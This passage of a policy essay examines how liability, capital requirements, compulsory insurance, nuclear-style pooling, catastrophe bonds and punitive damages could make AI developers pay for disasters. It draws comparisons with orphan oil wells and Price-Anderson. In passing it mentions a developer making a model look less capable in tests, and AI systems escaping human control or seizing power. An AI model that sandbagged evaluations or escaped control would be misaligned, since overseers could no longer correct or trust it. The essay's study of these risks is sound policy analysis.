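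The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells despite the rule. A likely reason is that bonds are often too small. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that requirements in 11 of 13 states did not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

Large companies also sell old wells to small ones. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and the gap was about 9 points for wells that large firms sold to small ones. Some of these sales make economic sense because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well producing for longer, but the sales also let a rich company pass its cleanup costs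 to a buyer that may never pay them.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

A bond or insurance policy can make a firm more careful if the price rises with the firm's risk. Underground fuel tanks at gas stations provide a test. Many states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks and charged tank owners a flat fee, so replacing an old tank did not save the owner anything. Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak.

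Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* estimates that it prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, with an average cleanup cost of $125,000. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work where fines do not, since small firms escape fines by going bankrupt.

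Michigan's tank owners had cover both before and after the change, so the improvement came from how insurers priced that cover. A requirement to be insured would not have achieved it alone.

### Minimum assets compared with compulsory insurance

Shavell's 2005 paper compares a minimum-asset rule with compulsory insurance. The first requires a firm to own assets worth a certain amount before it may carry on a dangerous activity. The second requires the firm's assets and liability cover together to reach the required amount.

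The minimum-asset rule keeps out the firms with the least to lose, which would take the least care and have the weakest reason to avoid a harmful activity. But it also keeps out some poor firms whose activity is worth more than the harm it does, so Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Suppose the harm is $10 billion and the requirement falls from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. The firms this admits can pay for 99% of the harm, so they behave almost as well as firms that could pay for all of it, and society gains from their worthwhile activities.

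In Shavell's basic model, the rule doesn't make anyone more careful, because each firm's assets are fixed and the rule only determines which firms can operate. A real company can raise money to qualify, and its owners then take more care because they have more to lose. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, a developer that had to raise its assets from $10 billion to $30 billion would increase its safety spending from zero to $550 million, and the risk would fall from 5% to 1.67%. Shavell concludes that requirements should be higher when firms can raise assets, though still below the size of the harm if raising them is costly.

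Insurance lets a firm with few assets operate if it can afford the premium. Without insurance, a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can observe how careful the person is, a precaution that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 on the premium. The same precaution saves an uninsured person $100 in expected payments.

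If the insurer can't observe how careful someone is, insurance makes that person less careful. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million claim would lose everything with or without $500,000 of coverage, but after paying a $30,000 premium they have only $170,000 to lose.

The size of this effect matters for AI. The developer with $30 billion might cause a $100 billion disaster, for which it would be strictly liable. Suppose the law requires it to have $100 billion in assets and insurance combined, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

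| | Care | Risk of disaster | Premium | Cost of a release to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.55 | 1.67% | – | 1.05 | 2.22 |
| Insurer observes care | 1.15 | 0.50% | 0.35 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Insurer cannot observe care | 0.53 | 1.74% | 1.24 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

In this example, an insurer that can observe how careful the developer is solves the whole problem. An insurer that can't observe this makes the developer slightly less careful, but still makes it count the full cost of releasing the model. In the earlier example, the developer released a model that was worth $1.3 billion to it. It would not have done so with either kind of insurer. Insurance can therefore prevent disasters even when it doesn't make developers more careful, because it discourages releases that aren't worth the risk.

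Shavell adds that these rules tend to do harm when a firm's only potential victims are customers who understand the danger, since the market already gives the firm a reason to be careful. This exception would not cover a chatbot for children, who are poor judges of its dangers.

### Can insurers judge an AI developer?

There are thousands of fuel tank leaks in the United States each year, so insurers know which kinds of tank leak most, and they can find out how old a tank is. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so insurers have no past losses to use in calculating a premium.

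According to Trout, insurance can reduce harm only if firms would otherwise take too little care and the insurer does enough to offset the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout thinks the first condition holds for AI developers, particularly for catastrophes that harm people who are not their customers. The second depends on the insurer, which can inspect the developer, charge it according to its risk, refuse to pay after gross negligence, or make cover conditional on particular safety practices. But Trout also cites critics who found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, accepting safety measures that exist only on paper, and even encouraging clients to hide information.

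To encourage care, an insurer has to know which precautions work and whether the developer has taken them. It could learn much of this by testing models before release and checking who can copy their weights, if the developer gave it access. It would also need to know how likely a disaster is, which is harder to learn, but it could insist on those precautions without knowing whether the risk was 0.5% or 2%.

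But insurance discourages unwise releases only if the insurer gets the overall level of risk about right. Suppose the insurer in the last row of the table wrongly believed the risk was 0.5% and charged $350 million. The developer would then release any model worth more than about $1.4 billion to it, although a release would cost society about $2.2 billion. An error this large is quite possible, because insurers have no past disasters to learn from.

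The insurer may also be unable to pay. An insurer with $20 billion that insures against a $70 billion loss is judgment-proof too, and its owners have the same reason to ignore the worst outcomes. The thrifts' insurer was in a similar position in the 1980s. A compulsory insurance law therefore has to regulate insurers' capital as well. Current AI cover is tiny compared with the amounts in the table.

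Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes, since broad coverage with low limits would mostly pay for routine claims. A single specialized insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, would cover the few largest developers. This would prevent insurers from competing by charging too little or inspecting too lightly. Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear without a legal requirement. Trout would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a captive with no other money leaves the risk with that company.

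Insurers could probably judge a developer's precautions well enough to improve them, but they can't yet price a catastrophe with any confidence. That favors compulsory insurance with strong inspection rights, along with a minimum-capital rule that doesn't depend on estimating the premium.

### What a $5 billion requirement would do

A law that makes developers easier to sue solves the judgment-proof problem only if it also requires them to be able to pay damages.

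Suppose a developer must hold $5 billion before releasing a powerful model, and a start-up with $1 billion raises another $4 billion to comply. The table compares two possible disasters under strict liability.

| | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Victims receive per dollar of harm, without the rule | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Victims receive per dollar of harm, with the rule | 50 cents | 0.5 cents |
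| Worth paying to cut the risk by one percentage point, for society | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Worth paying for the same cut, for the developer without the rule | $10 million | $10 million |
| Worth paying for the same cut, for the developer with the rule | $50 million | $50 million |

The rule makes a large difference for the smaller disaster. Under negligence it might solve the incentive problem entirely, because a developer in the earlier model took full care when it could pay for about 37% of the harm, and this one could pay for half. For the trillion-dollar disaster, victims would still get almost nothing. The start-up would now spend $30 million on a precaution that cut the risk by a percentage point, which it would have refused to do without the rule, but it still wouldn't spend $60 million. To cover half of the $1 trillion, the requirement would have to be $500 billion, more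 than twice what Anthropic probably holds in cash. Only a pool of developers or a government could plausibly cover that much.

A fixed amount also treats very different AI models alike. New Mexico considered requiring a flat $150,000 of security for each idle or low-producing well. Arscott (2025), an economist testifying for the state's independent producers, objected in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* that plugging costs there had ranged from about $8,000 to over $1.1 million. The proposal would also have applied the $150,000 to all of an operator's wells once more than 15% of them were idle or low-producing. In one of his examples, an operator with ten wells would need $400,000 of security, but $1.5 million if one more of those wells became low-producing.

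An AI rule with one threshold would create a similar jump. A developer just below it would have good reason to stay there, perhaps by making its model look less capable in tests. A sliding scale would avoid this. The requirement might start at $50 million for a model that could cause a few serious accidents and rise to many billions for one that could help someone build a biological weapon. Regulators would have to assess what each model can do, which is difficult, but they would not have to estimate the probability of disaster.

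### Which assets count, and which company must hold them

The rule should count only assets that would keep their value after a disaster, such as cash and government bonds. Chips lose value quickly, and a disaster might make a developer's models worthless. In the thrift crisis, regulators let thrifts count doubtful assets, and many looked solvent on paper until they failed.

Arscott says that an oil producer's cost of capital can be 10% a year or more. At 10%, holding $5 billion in safe assets would cost $500 million a year. The actual cost of a reserve of government bonds would probably be lower, because the bonds earn interest and investors bear little risk on that part of their money. A young company could still have trouble raising $5 billion that it was not allowed to spend.

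Borrowed money should not count in full toward the reserve. If a developer borrowed the entire $5 billion, its owners would have none of their own money at stake. The lender might watch the developer closely, but it would also want collateral. Texas deals with part of this problem by giving the state a claim on an insolvent producer's assets that ranks ahead of secured lenders, as Boomhower notes. An AI rule could similarly give victims first claim on the reserve, since banks and computing suppliers might otherwise take most of it.

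Each company that trains or releases a model should have to hold its own reserve, even if it belongs to a group. If the rule counted the group's total instead, a parent could keep the money out of the subsidiary that takes the risks, and victims would have to pierce the corporate veil to reach it. A binding guarantee from the parent would be a reasonable alternative, as long as the parent could not use the same $5 billion to back several subsidiaries.

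### When the rule should start and stop

Texas could enforce its rule through licenses that producers already had to renew every year. The simplest equivalent for AI would be to check a developer's assets before each major release. But a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or the developer loses control of it during internal use. For the most capable models, the requirement should therefore begin before training ends, though perhaps with a smaller amount.

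The requirement also has to continue after the product is withdrawn. Texas accepts prepaid insurance for plugging a particular well, and *Tex. Nat. Resources Code Section 91.104* provides that nobody can cancel the policy and that it lasts until the well is plugged. A developer that shuts down an online model could likewise keep its reserve or buy insurance for several more years, since some injuries and stolen copies are discovered late.

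A required reserve doesn't help if the developer can pay it out to shareholders the day after a release. The rule should forbid dividends, share buybacks and loans to affiliates that would take the reserve below the minimum. Fraudulent-transfer law often can't undo such payments when they come before a disaster, so a direct ban would add protection. Before a developer sells a model or moves it to another company, the new owner should have to meet the same requirement. Otherwise, developers could transfer models to companies with little capital, as large oil companies do with old wells.

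Regulators also need to decide in advance what happens when a developer falls below the minimum. Otherwise they may relax the rules, as they did for the thrifts, just when the developer has most reason to rush out a model. The developer should have to stop new releases well before its reserve is gone, and the regulator should have little discretion to waive this requirement.

### Models that anyone can download

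Open-weight models are the hardest case for these requirements. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or block a dangerous user, so it has no equivalent of plugging the well. A start-up or university may publish a model for free and so earn nothing from it to pay an insurance premium. The model may still be very valuable to others, which makes publishing it the kind of worthwhile activity that Shavell worried a minimum-asset rule would exclude.

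Exempting all open-weight models would be a mistake. A company could avoid the rule by publishing its weights, and the most dangerous models would be the ones with no money set aside to pay for the harm they cause. A better rule would exempt open models below a certain level of capability and apply in full above it. Because the developer can't limit the harm once the weights are public, it should buy long-term insurance before publishing them. If no insurer would sell such cover at any price, that would be a reason to examine the release more closely, although it might show only that insurers dislike unfamiliar risks.

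Companies that adapt an open model and sell it should have to hold capital, bonds or insurance based on what their own product can do. American law is also easier to enforce against them than against a foreign developer with no American assets. It could require companies that host or sell such a developer's model in the United States to hold the security instead, but this would not stop people from downloading copies elsewhere.

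### Do these rules protect large companies?

A $5 billion reserve would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's value at its IPO price and at least fifty times the assets Character.AI listed in bankruptcy. Large developers could therefore support the rule knowing it would cost them little and remove some competitors.

The Texas evidence partly supports this charge. Small producers left or shrank, and large ones gained leases. But the small producers had competed with an unfair advantage, because they could leave some of their cleanup costs to others. Large firms had better environmental records, so moving wells to them made the industry cleaner. Arscott quotes Boomhower's own warning that the cost of arranging bonds can push out firms that would otherwise operate profitably, so some of the departures were probably a real loss.

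Losing small firms would matter more in AI than in Texas oil. Texas had thousands of producers, and each had little effect on the price of oil. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so removing one or two challengers could raise prices and slow down research. With less competition, each remaining developer would have more future profits to lose, which might make it more careful. Keeley thought limited competition had once had this effect on banks. But a larger developer could release a dangerous model to more people at once.

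Most of the damage to competition is avoidable. A sliding scale would exempt start-ups with low-risk products, and letting firms use insurance or bonds instead of cash would help those that are careful but not rich. In one of Shavell's examples, compulsory insurance lets in people whose activity is worthwhile but whom a pure asset rule would keep out. This works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. If a government introduced the rule before they were, it would in practice be requiring cash.

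A requirement to hold capital, bonds or insurance would stop a start-up from releasing a model capable of causing a $10 billion disaster if the firm could find neither investors nor an insurer to back it. In most cases it should, because otherwise strangers would bear the risk without having agreed to it. The exception is a model with large public benefits that its developer cannot charge for. It would be better for the government to pay part of the premium openly for such a model than to waive the requirement, because the public would then know how much risk it was taking on.

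## Nuclear power: pooled liability and its proposed use for AI

A pool of developers could pay for a larger disaster than any one of them could. American nuclear operators have shared liability for one another's accidents since the 1970s, and several proposals would create a similar pool for AI developers.

### The Price-Anderson system

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear plants. The current amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Every nuclear site must carry the most liability insurance it can buy, which is now $500 million. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the system share the rest equally, up to $158 million per reactor. These payments could total $15 billion. With a 5% surcharge and the site's own insurance, the amount available for one accident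 would be about $16.3 billion.

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of harm. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor operators split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays the same $100 million as the others, or 1% of the harm.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average annual premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million. Operators pay nothing for the second layer until there is an accident, because it is a promise to pay rather than a fund. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the payments as deferred premiums that come entirely from the industry. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

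Operators owe nothing above the cap. Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of that damage.

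In exchange for the cap, operators must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. The system also pays quickly, at least for small accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and made up the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

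### Do operators watch one another?

Since an accident anywhere could cost every operator money, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. They inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up in 1979 and which sends teams of engineers to members' plants.

Shared liability was probably not the main reason. At that time, an accident elsewhere could cost an operator at most $5 million per reactor. Three Mile Island had just shown operators that one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them, which was a much larger threat.

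The payments are larger now, but they still give a single operator little reason to monitor another operator's plant. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole second layer. If better inspections halved the risk at one reactor, an operator with one reactor elsewhere would save about $8,000 a year on average, and all the operators together would save about $750,000. It therefore makes sense for them to pay for a joint inspector, but not for any of them to do the inspecting alone. AI has far fewer leading developers, so each would have a larger stake in what the others do.

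### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Act say it subsidizes nuclear power, because operators don't pay for harm above the liability cap and so need less insurance. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody can measure well. If an accident at one reactor did $100 billion of harm, $83.7 billion would be above the cap. That protection is worth about $8.4 million a year per reactor if the yearly risk of such an accident is 1 in 10,000, but about $84,000 if it is 1 in a million.

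The Act's effect also depends on what would happen without it. An operator with $5 billion in assets could never pay more than that, so its victims are better off with a claim on $16.3 billion. Supporters can fairly say that the operator could not pay an unlimited debt, while the industry can probably pay the limited one that replaces it. But a company worth $30 billion would keep almost all of its money under the Act, when it might lose everything under ordinary liability.

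The Price-Anderson Act is worse at deterrence than at compensation. After a disaster, the $5 billion operator would lose its plant and about $166 million per reactor, instead of everything it has. The value of their plants, together with federal licensing and inspection, probably does more to keep operators careful than their liability to the public. An AI pool that copied the Act without similar regulation could make developers less careful.

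### Four ways to share AI losses

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes adapting the layered structure for AI. Each developer would have to buy insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the largest ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organization GovAI, mentions a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government backstops as possible tools for catastrophic AI risks.

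Four proposals go into more detail about harm that no single developer could pay for. Friedman would make developers pay whatever a failed rival could not. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer that the developers own. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) would bring in outside investors through catastrophe bonds. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would have the government cover disasters and charge developers a fee in advance. The table's entry for the mutual describes how such insurers usually work.

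| | Who pays for the disaster | When developers pay | Trigger | What lowers a developer's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The other leading developers | Afterward | The responsible developer runs out of money | A lower score on a formula for riskiness |
| Mutual insurer | The members, through the insurer | Beforehand, and afterward if the insurer needs more | A covered claim against a member | Inspections that find it safer |
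| Catastrophe bonds | Investors who bought the bonds | Every year, as interest | A court award, a measured event or a total of industry losses | A better safety rating |
| Government indemnity | The government | Before each large training run | A disaster the program covers | Lower risk estimates from experts |

### Free-riding in a pool of five developers

Suppose five equal developers agree to split the cost of any disaster equally. One of them could spend $300 million on a precaution that would save the pool $1 billion in expected losses. Its share of the saving is only $200 million, so it doesn't buy the precaution, even though the group would gain $700 million. The other four have the same reason to spend too little on precautions.

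The model used for the hypothetical developer shows how harmful this could be. A strictly liable developer with $30 billion in assets, facing a possible $100 billion disaster, spent $550 million on care, which reduced the risk to 1.67%. If five such developers split the cost of a disaster equally, victims are paid in full, but the developer that caused it pays only $20 billion. Each developer therefore cuts its spending on care to $350 million, and its risk of causing a disaster rises to 2.5%.

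Friedman's main remedy is to make the responsible developer pay until it has nothing left. State guaranty funds, the model for his proposal, likewise pay an insurer's customers only after the insurer fails. In the example, the responsible developer pays its full $30 billion and the other four pay $17.5 billion each. The responsible developer's incentive is the same as without a pool, so the risk returns to 1.67%, and victims still recover everything.

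The other four now have a reason to step in. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, expects developers in this position to make joint safety agreements and share tools for making models safer. With these numbers, if all five agreed to take the efficient amount of care, each would spend an extra $600 million but be about $570 million better off overall, because its rivals' disasters would cost it much less. But any one of them could gain about $250 million by signing and then going back to its old spending on care. The agreement would work only if members could inspect one another's safety work, which rivals with valuable secrets might resist. Such close cooperation could also help them fix prices or delay products together. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Congress would need to draft that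 exemption narrowly.

Friedman also considers starting the shared payments before the responsible developer is ruined, because its failure might interrupt important safety work or let less scrupulous companies acquire its staff and assets. But if the developer in the example had to pay only half of its assets, the risk of disaster would double to 3.33%. Friedman suggests offsetting this by requiring the developer to repay the pool's money as a loan, or by denying it government grants and legal protections. A loan would help only if the developer earned enough afterward to repay it.

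Each developer's share of a rival's disaster would depend on a formula that might include its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. The formula would be easy to administer, but those inputs mostly measure size. A developer could double its safety testing and still owe the same share, yet it would owe more if it sold more subscriptions to a harmless product. The formula would need to include safety audit results to reward care.

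Deciding who should belong to the pool is also hard. Price-Anderson leaves reactors below 100 megawatts out of the second layer. An AI pool that left out small developers would exclude the ones least able to pay damages. If it included them, a company with $200 billion could owe large sums for harm caused by a start-up it knew nothing about. A sensible compromise would be to admit any developer whose model was dangerous enough, but require it to have some of its own capital or insurance.

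### A mutual insurer

In a mutual, the customers own the insurer, so they share its profits and losses. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 to insure houses against fire. It spread knowledge of how to prevent fires and encouraged people to build with brick. Nuclear operators own a mutual too, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which provides the $1.06 billion of cover that each site must have for cleaning up its own property.

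Under Dattani's proposal, a mutual insurer would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. The reviews would provide expert investigation of what went wrong, which most lawsuits lack because they end in settlements drafted by lawyers. Members would also have more reason to share information with their own insurer than with an individual rival.

A mutual can solve the free-riding problem if it charges each member for that member's own risk. If a fully covered developer cut its chance of causing a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, its premium should fall by $1 billion. If all five paid the same premium, free-riding would return. The members would therefore have to let the mutual raise a powerful member's premium or refuse to cover its next model, and the largest developer might threaten to leave. A law requiring developers to have cover would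 make that threat less credible, provided they could not easily buy it elsewhere.

A young mutual would also have little money. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year, it would have $10 billion after two years without claims, enough to cover a tenth of the damage in the example. It would need outside money or the power to charge its members more after a disaster, as under Price-Anderson.

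### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors interest every year. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the money goes toward covering the damage, and the investors lose some or all of what they put in. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

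AI Frontiers assumes that investors in an AI bond would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand 10% to 14% in interest because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers paid about $10 million each, their payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same interest rates, $100 billion of cover would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year.

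The interest would depend partly on an independent rating of the developer's safety. Suppose a developer with $500 million of cover halved its risk, so that investors expected to lose 1% a year instead of 2%. At the cheaper end of this range, its interest rate would fall from 10% to 5%, saving it $25 million a year. That is five times the reduction in investors' expected losses, so expensive cover gives the developer a stronger incentive to take care than fairly priced insurance would. But halving the risk cost $347 million in the model, so a bond this small would not give the developer enough reason to do it.

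Choosing what should trigger a payout is difficult. Waiting for a court award would be accurate but slow. Using a measured event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment, but could trigger a payout when there was little harm or miss a disaster entirely. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but would bring back free-riding. AI Frontiers suggests moving money into escrow when a measured failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. The money would then be set aside, although victims might still wait years for it.

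### Government indemnity with a fee in advance

Trout's scheme would require developers to pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. In return, the government would cover the disasters their models caused. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each disaster was in a regular survey.

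A fee equal to the expected harm would largely remove the judgment-proof problem. Under strict liability, the developer with $10 billion took no care against a $100 billion disaster. If the fee fell as the developer took more care, it would spend $1.15 billion on care and pay a $500 million fee for the remaining 0.5% risk. It could pay this without having $100 billion, because the fee is based on the expected harm.

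This depends on the fee responding to care, which Trout's version might not do very well. Trout criticizes the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. But Trout also recommends tying the AI fee to effective compute, which is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the experts were surveyed only about models of a given size, two developers training models of that size would pay the same fee, however different their precautions. Trout also mentions individual fees, which would reward care better but would require the experts to know a good deal about each developer's safety work.

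To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which experts give their own answers and predict how others will answer. Suppose 30% say that a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the group predicted on average that only 20% would say so. The experts who gave that answer earn a reward because it was more common than predicted. People usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others think it is, so they do best by reporting it honestly if they believe that most others will too.

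Developers would still gain from understating the risk. The agency could ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would keep developers to a small minority of respondents and fine any that colluded. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests insurers as another source of estimates. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter would have it require them to price the most severe AI risks too.

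Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, which each developer has reason to leave to others because everyone can use the results. The government would add money to projects that attracted many contributors. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total, but if one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

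Fees spent on research can't compensate victims, so taxpayers would pay for a disaster. This may be acceptable, since the public would probably pay for much of it anyway. But if the government covers developers' losses and sets the wrong fee, little else in the scheme gives developers a reason to be careful. The Department of Energy covers the whole nuclear liability of the contractors that run its facilities, currently up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can fine them for safety violations, and their staff can be prosecuted for deliberate ones. An AI indemnity would need similar penalties.

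### Could one disaster empty the pool?

Pools work best when members' losses are independent, and AI developers' losses may not be. Developers use similar methods and much of the same training data, so a flaw in one model may exist in others, and an attacker might exploit several at once. A disaster at one developer could also lower the value of all of them if customers stopped trusting AI or governments restricted it. Similarly, Japan shut down its other reactors after Fukushima, most of them for years. If the United States did the same after an accident, operators would owe their largest payments when their reactors were earning nothing.

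The five developers in the example have $150 billion in total. The table shows how much victims would recover per dollar of harm if each disaster caused $100 billion of harm.

| | Developers' assets keep their value | Developers' assets lose half their value |
|---|---|---|
| One disaster | 100 cents | 75 cents |
| Two disasters at once | 75 cents | 38 cents |

The pool is weaker but still has money, and victims get more than the 30 cents they would get from one developer alone. The pool would be at greater risk if most of its members' wealth were in AI shares. The other developers would have to sell new shares to fund their payments, just as investors were leaving the industry. Anthropic's roughly $200 billion in cash would hold its value, though the company's suppliers might claim part of it.

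Catastrophe bonds deal with this problem better than the other private schemes, because the investors' money is already in safe assets. But AI Frontiers acknowledges that investors could lose this money just when their AI shares were falling, so some may not want to buy the bonds. Others might hedge by betting against technology stocks. The government is the only member of any of these schemes that could borrow trillions of dollars after a market crash.

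The more basic limit on pooling is the size of the disaster. Five equal developers can pay five times as much as one. That helps greatly with a $100 billion disaster, but in a $10 trillion disaster it raises what victims recover only from 0.3 cents on the dollar to 1.5 cents.

### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes using punitive damages to address harms too large for anyone to pay for. When a model caused a smaller accident of a related kind, courts would charge its developer for the catastrophic risk as well. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

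Suppose a developer with $30 billion releases a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $3 million. The same weakness in the model has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of harm. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay 10% of that, or $1 billion.

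Without the punitive damages, a precaution that costs $300 million and halves both risks would save the developer only about $6.5 million. The damages would add $500 million to that saving, so the developer would buy the precaution. They would have this effect even though no catastrophe has happened and no court could ever collect for one.

The award in this example is a hundred times the victims' losses. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional. Courts also normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Trout doubts that the proposal would survive a constitutional challenge and notes that it would require a major change in tort law.

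A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't occur. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would lead to an award of $1 billion, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 to an award of $100 billion. Weil replied in a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, that every program to reduce AI risk relies at least implicitly on such an estimate. That is true, but some rely on it more than others. A regulator can require a developer to protect its model from theft without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Random jury errors would matter less than they seem to, because a developer able to pay every award would care about the average. But Trout worries that developers would find good lawyers a better investment than safety.

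Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. In the example, a narrow fix might reduce the chance of the smaller accident from 10% to 1%. Expected punitive damages would then fall from $1 billion to $100 million, with no change in the danger of catastrophe. Weil would give more weight to accidents when the precautions against them also make the catastrophe less likely. This reduces the reward for a narrow fix, but courts would have to judge how closely two kinds of accident were related. A developer could also hide an accident, or pay victims generously to settle before a jury heard the case. Mandatory incident reporting would make hiding harder, and Weil's suggestion of sending part of the damages to a safety fund would give victims less reason to demand enormous settlements.

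The most serious objection is that a developer may be unable to pay the punitive damages either. If it had only $5 billion, it would expect to pay at most $500 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion. Even with $30 billion, it could pay the full amount only if the smaller accident were at least 3.3% likely, because a rarer one would need a larger award. Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, which would help in some places, but several states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance against punitive damages. If the developer went into liquidation, these damages would be paid only after its ordinary debts.

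Weil's punitive damages and Trout's advance fee require much the same estimate of catastrophic risk, but the fee is much easier to collect. A developer with $5 billion could pay a $1 billion fee before release but not a $10 billion judgment afterward. Punitive damages need no new agency, and courts could learn from a smaller accident before setting the amount. But they work only when smaller accidents are likely to precede a catastrophe, as Weil accepts in *The limits of liability*. For catastrophes, this gives the better case to critics who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives, rather than to Weil's argument that it should be the center of AI policy (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*).

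### When no court or insurer could function

If an AI system killed everyone or took control of the government, no court would hear the case and no insurer would pay. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such risks. A somewhat smaller disaster might leave courts working in some countries but exceed what any one state could handle. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that rival governments would easily agree to share the cost. An international convention on nuclear accidents currently adds only about $57 million to what American victims could receive.

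A promise to pay after such a disaster cannot make a developer more careful. A required reserve has little effect either, because the developer's owners would lose the money only when they were losing everything else. Requirements that apply beforehand, such as a fee, a limit on training or a license to release a model, can still affect the developer.

A fee that reflected these risks might amount to a ban. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone should carry a fee of $80 billion. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%. If one model accounted for a thousandth of that risk, its fee would be $4 trillion. No developer could pay this, and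 even if one could, it is unclear whether a government should accept the risk.

Direct restrictions are therefore more practical than prices for the largest risks. A regulator could require developers to show that a model could not escape human control before training or releasing it, just as nuclear operators need a license to run a reactor. However, regulators may know less than developers, and companies may move to countries with weaker rules. Penalties for breaking the restrictions would have to apply even when no harm resulted, because nobody would be left to impose them after a disaster of this kind.
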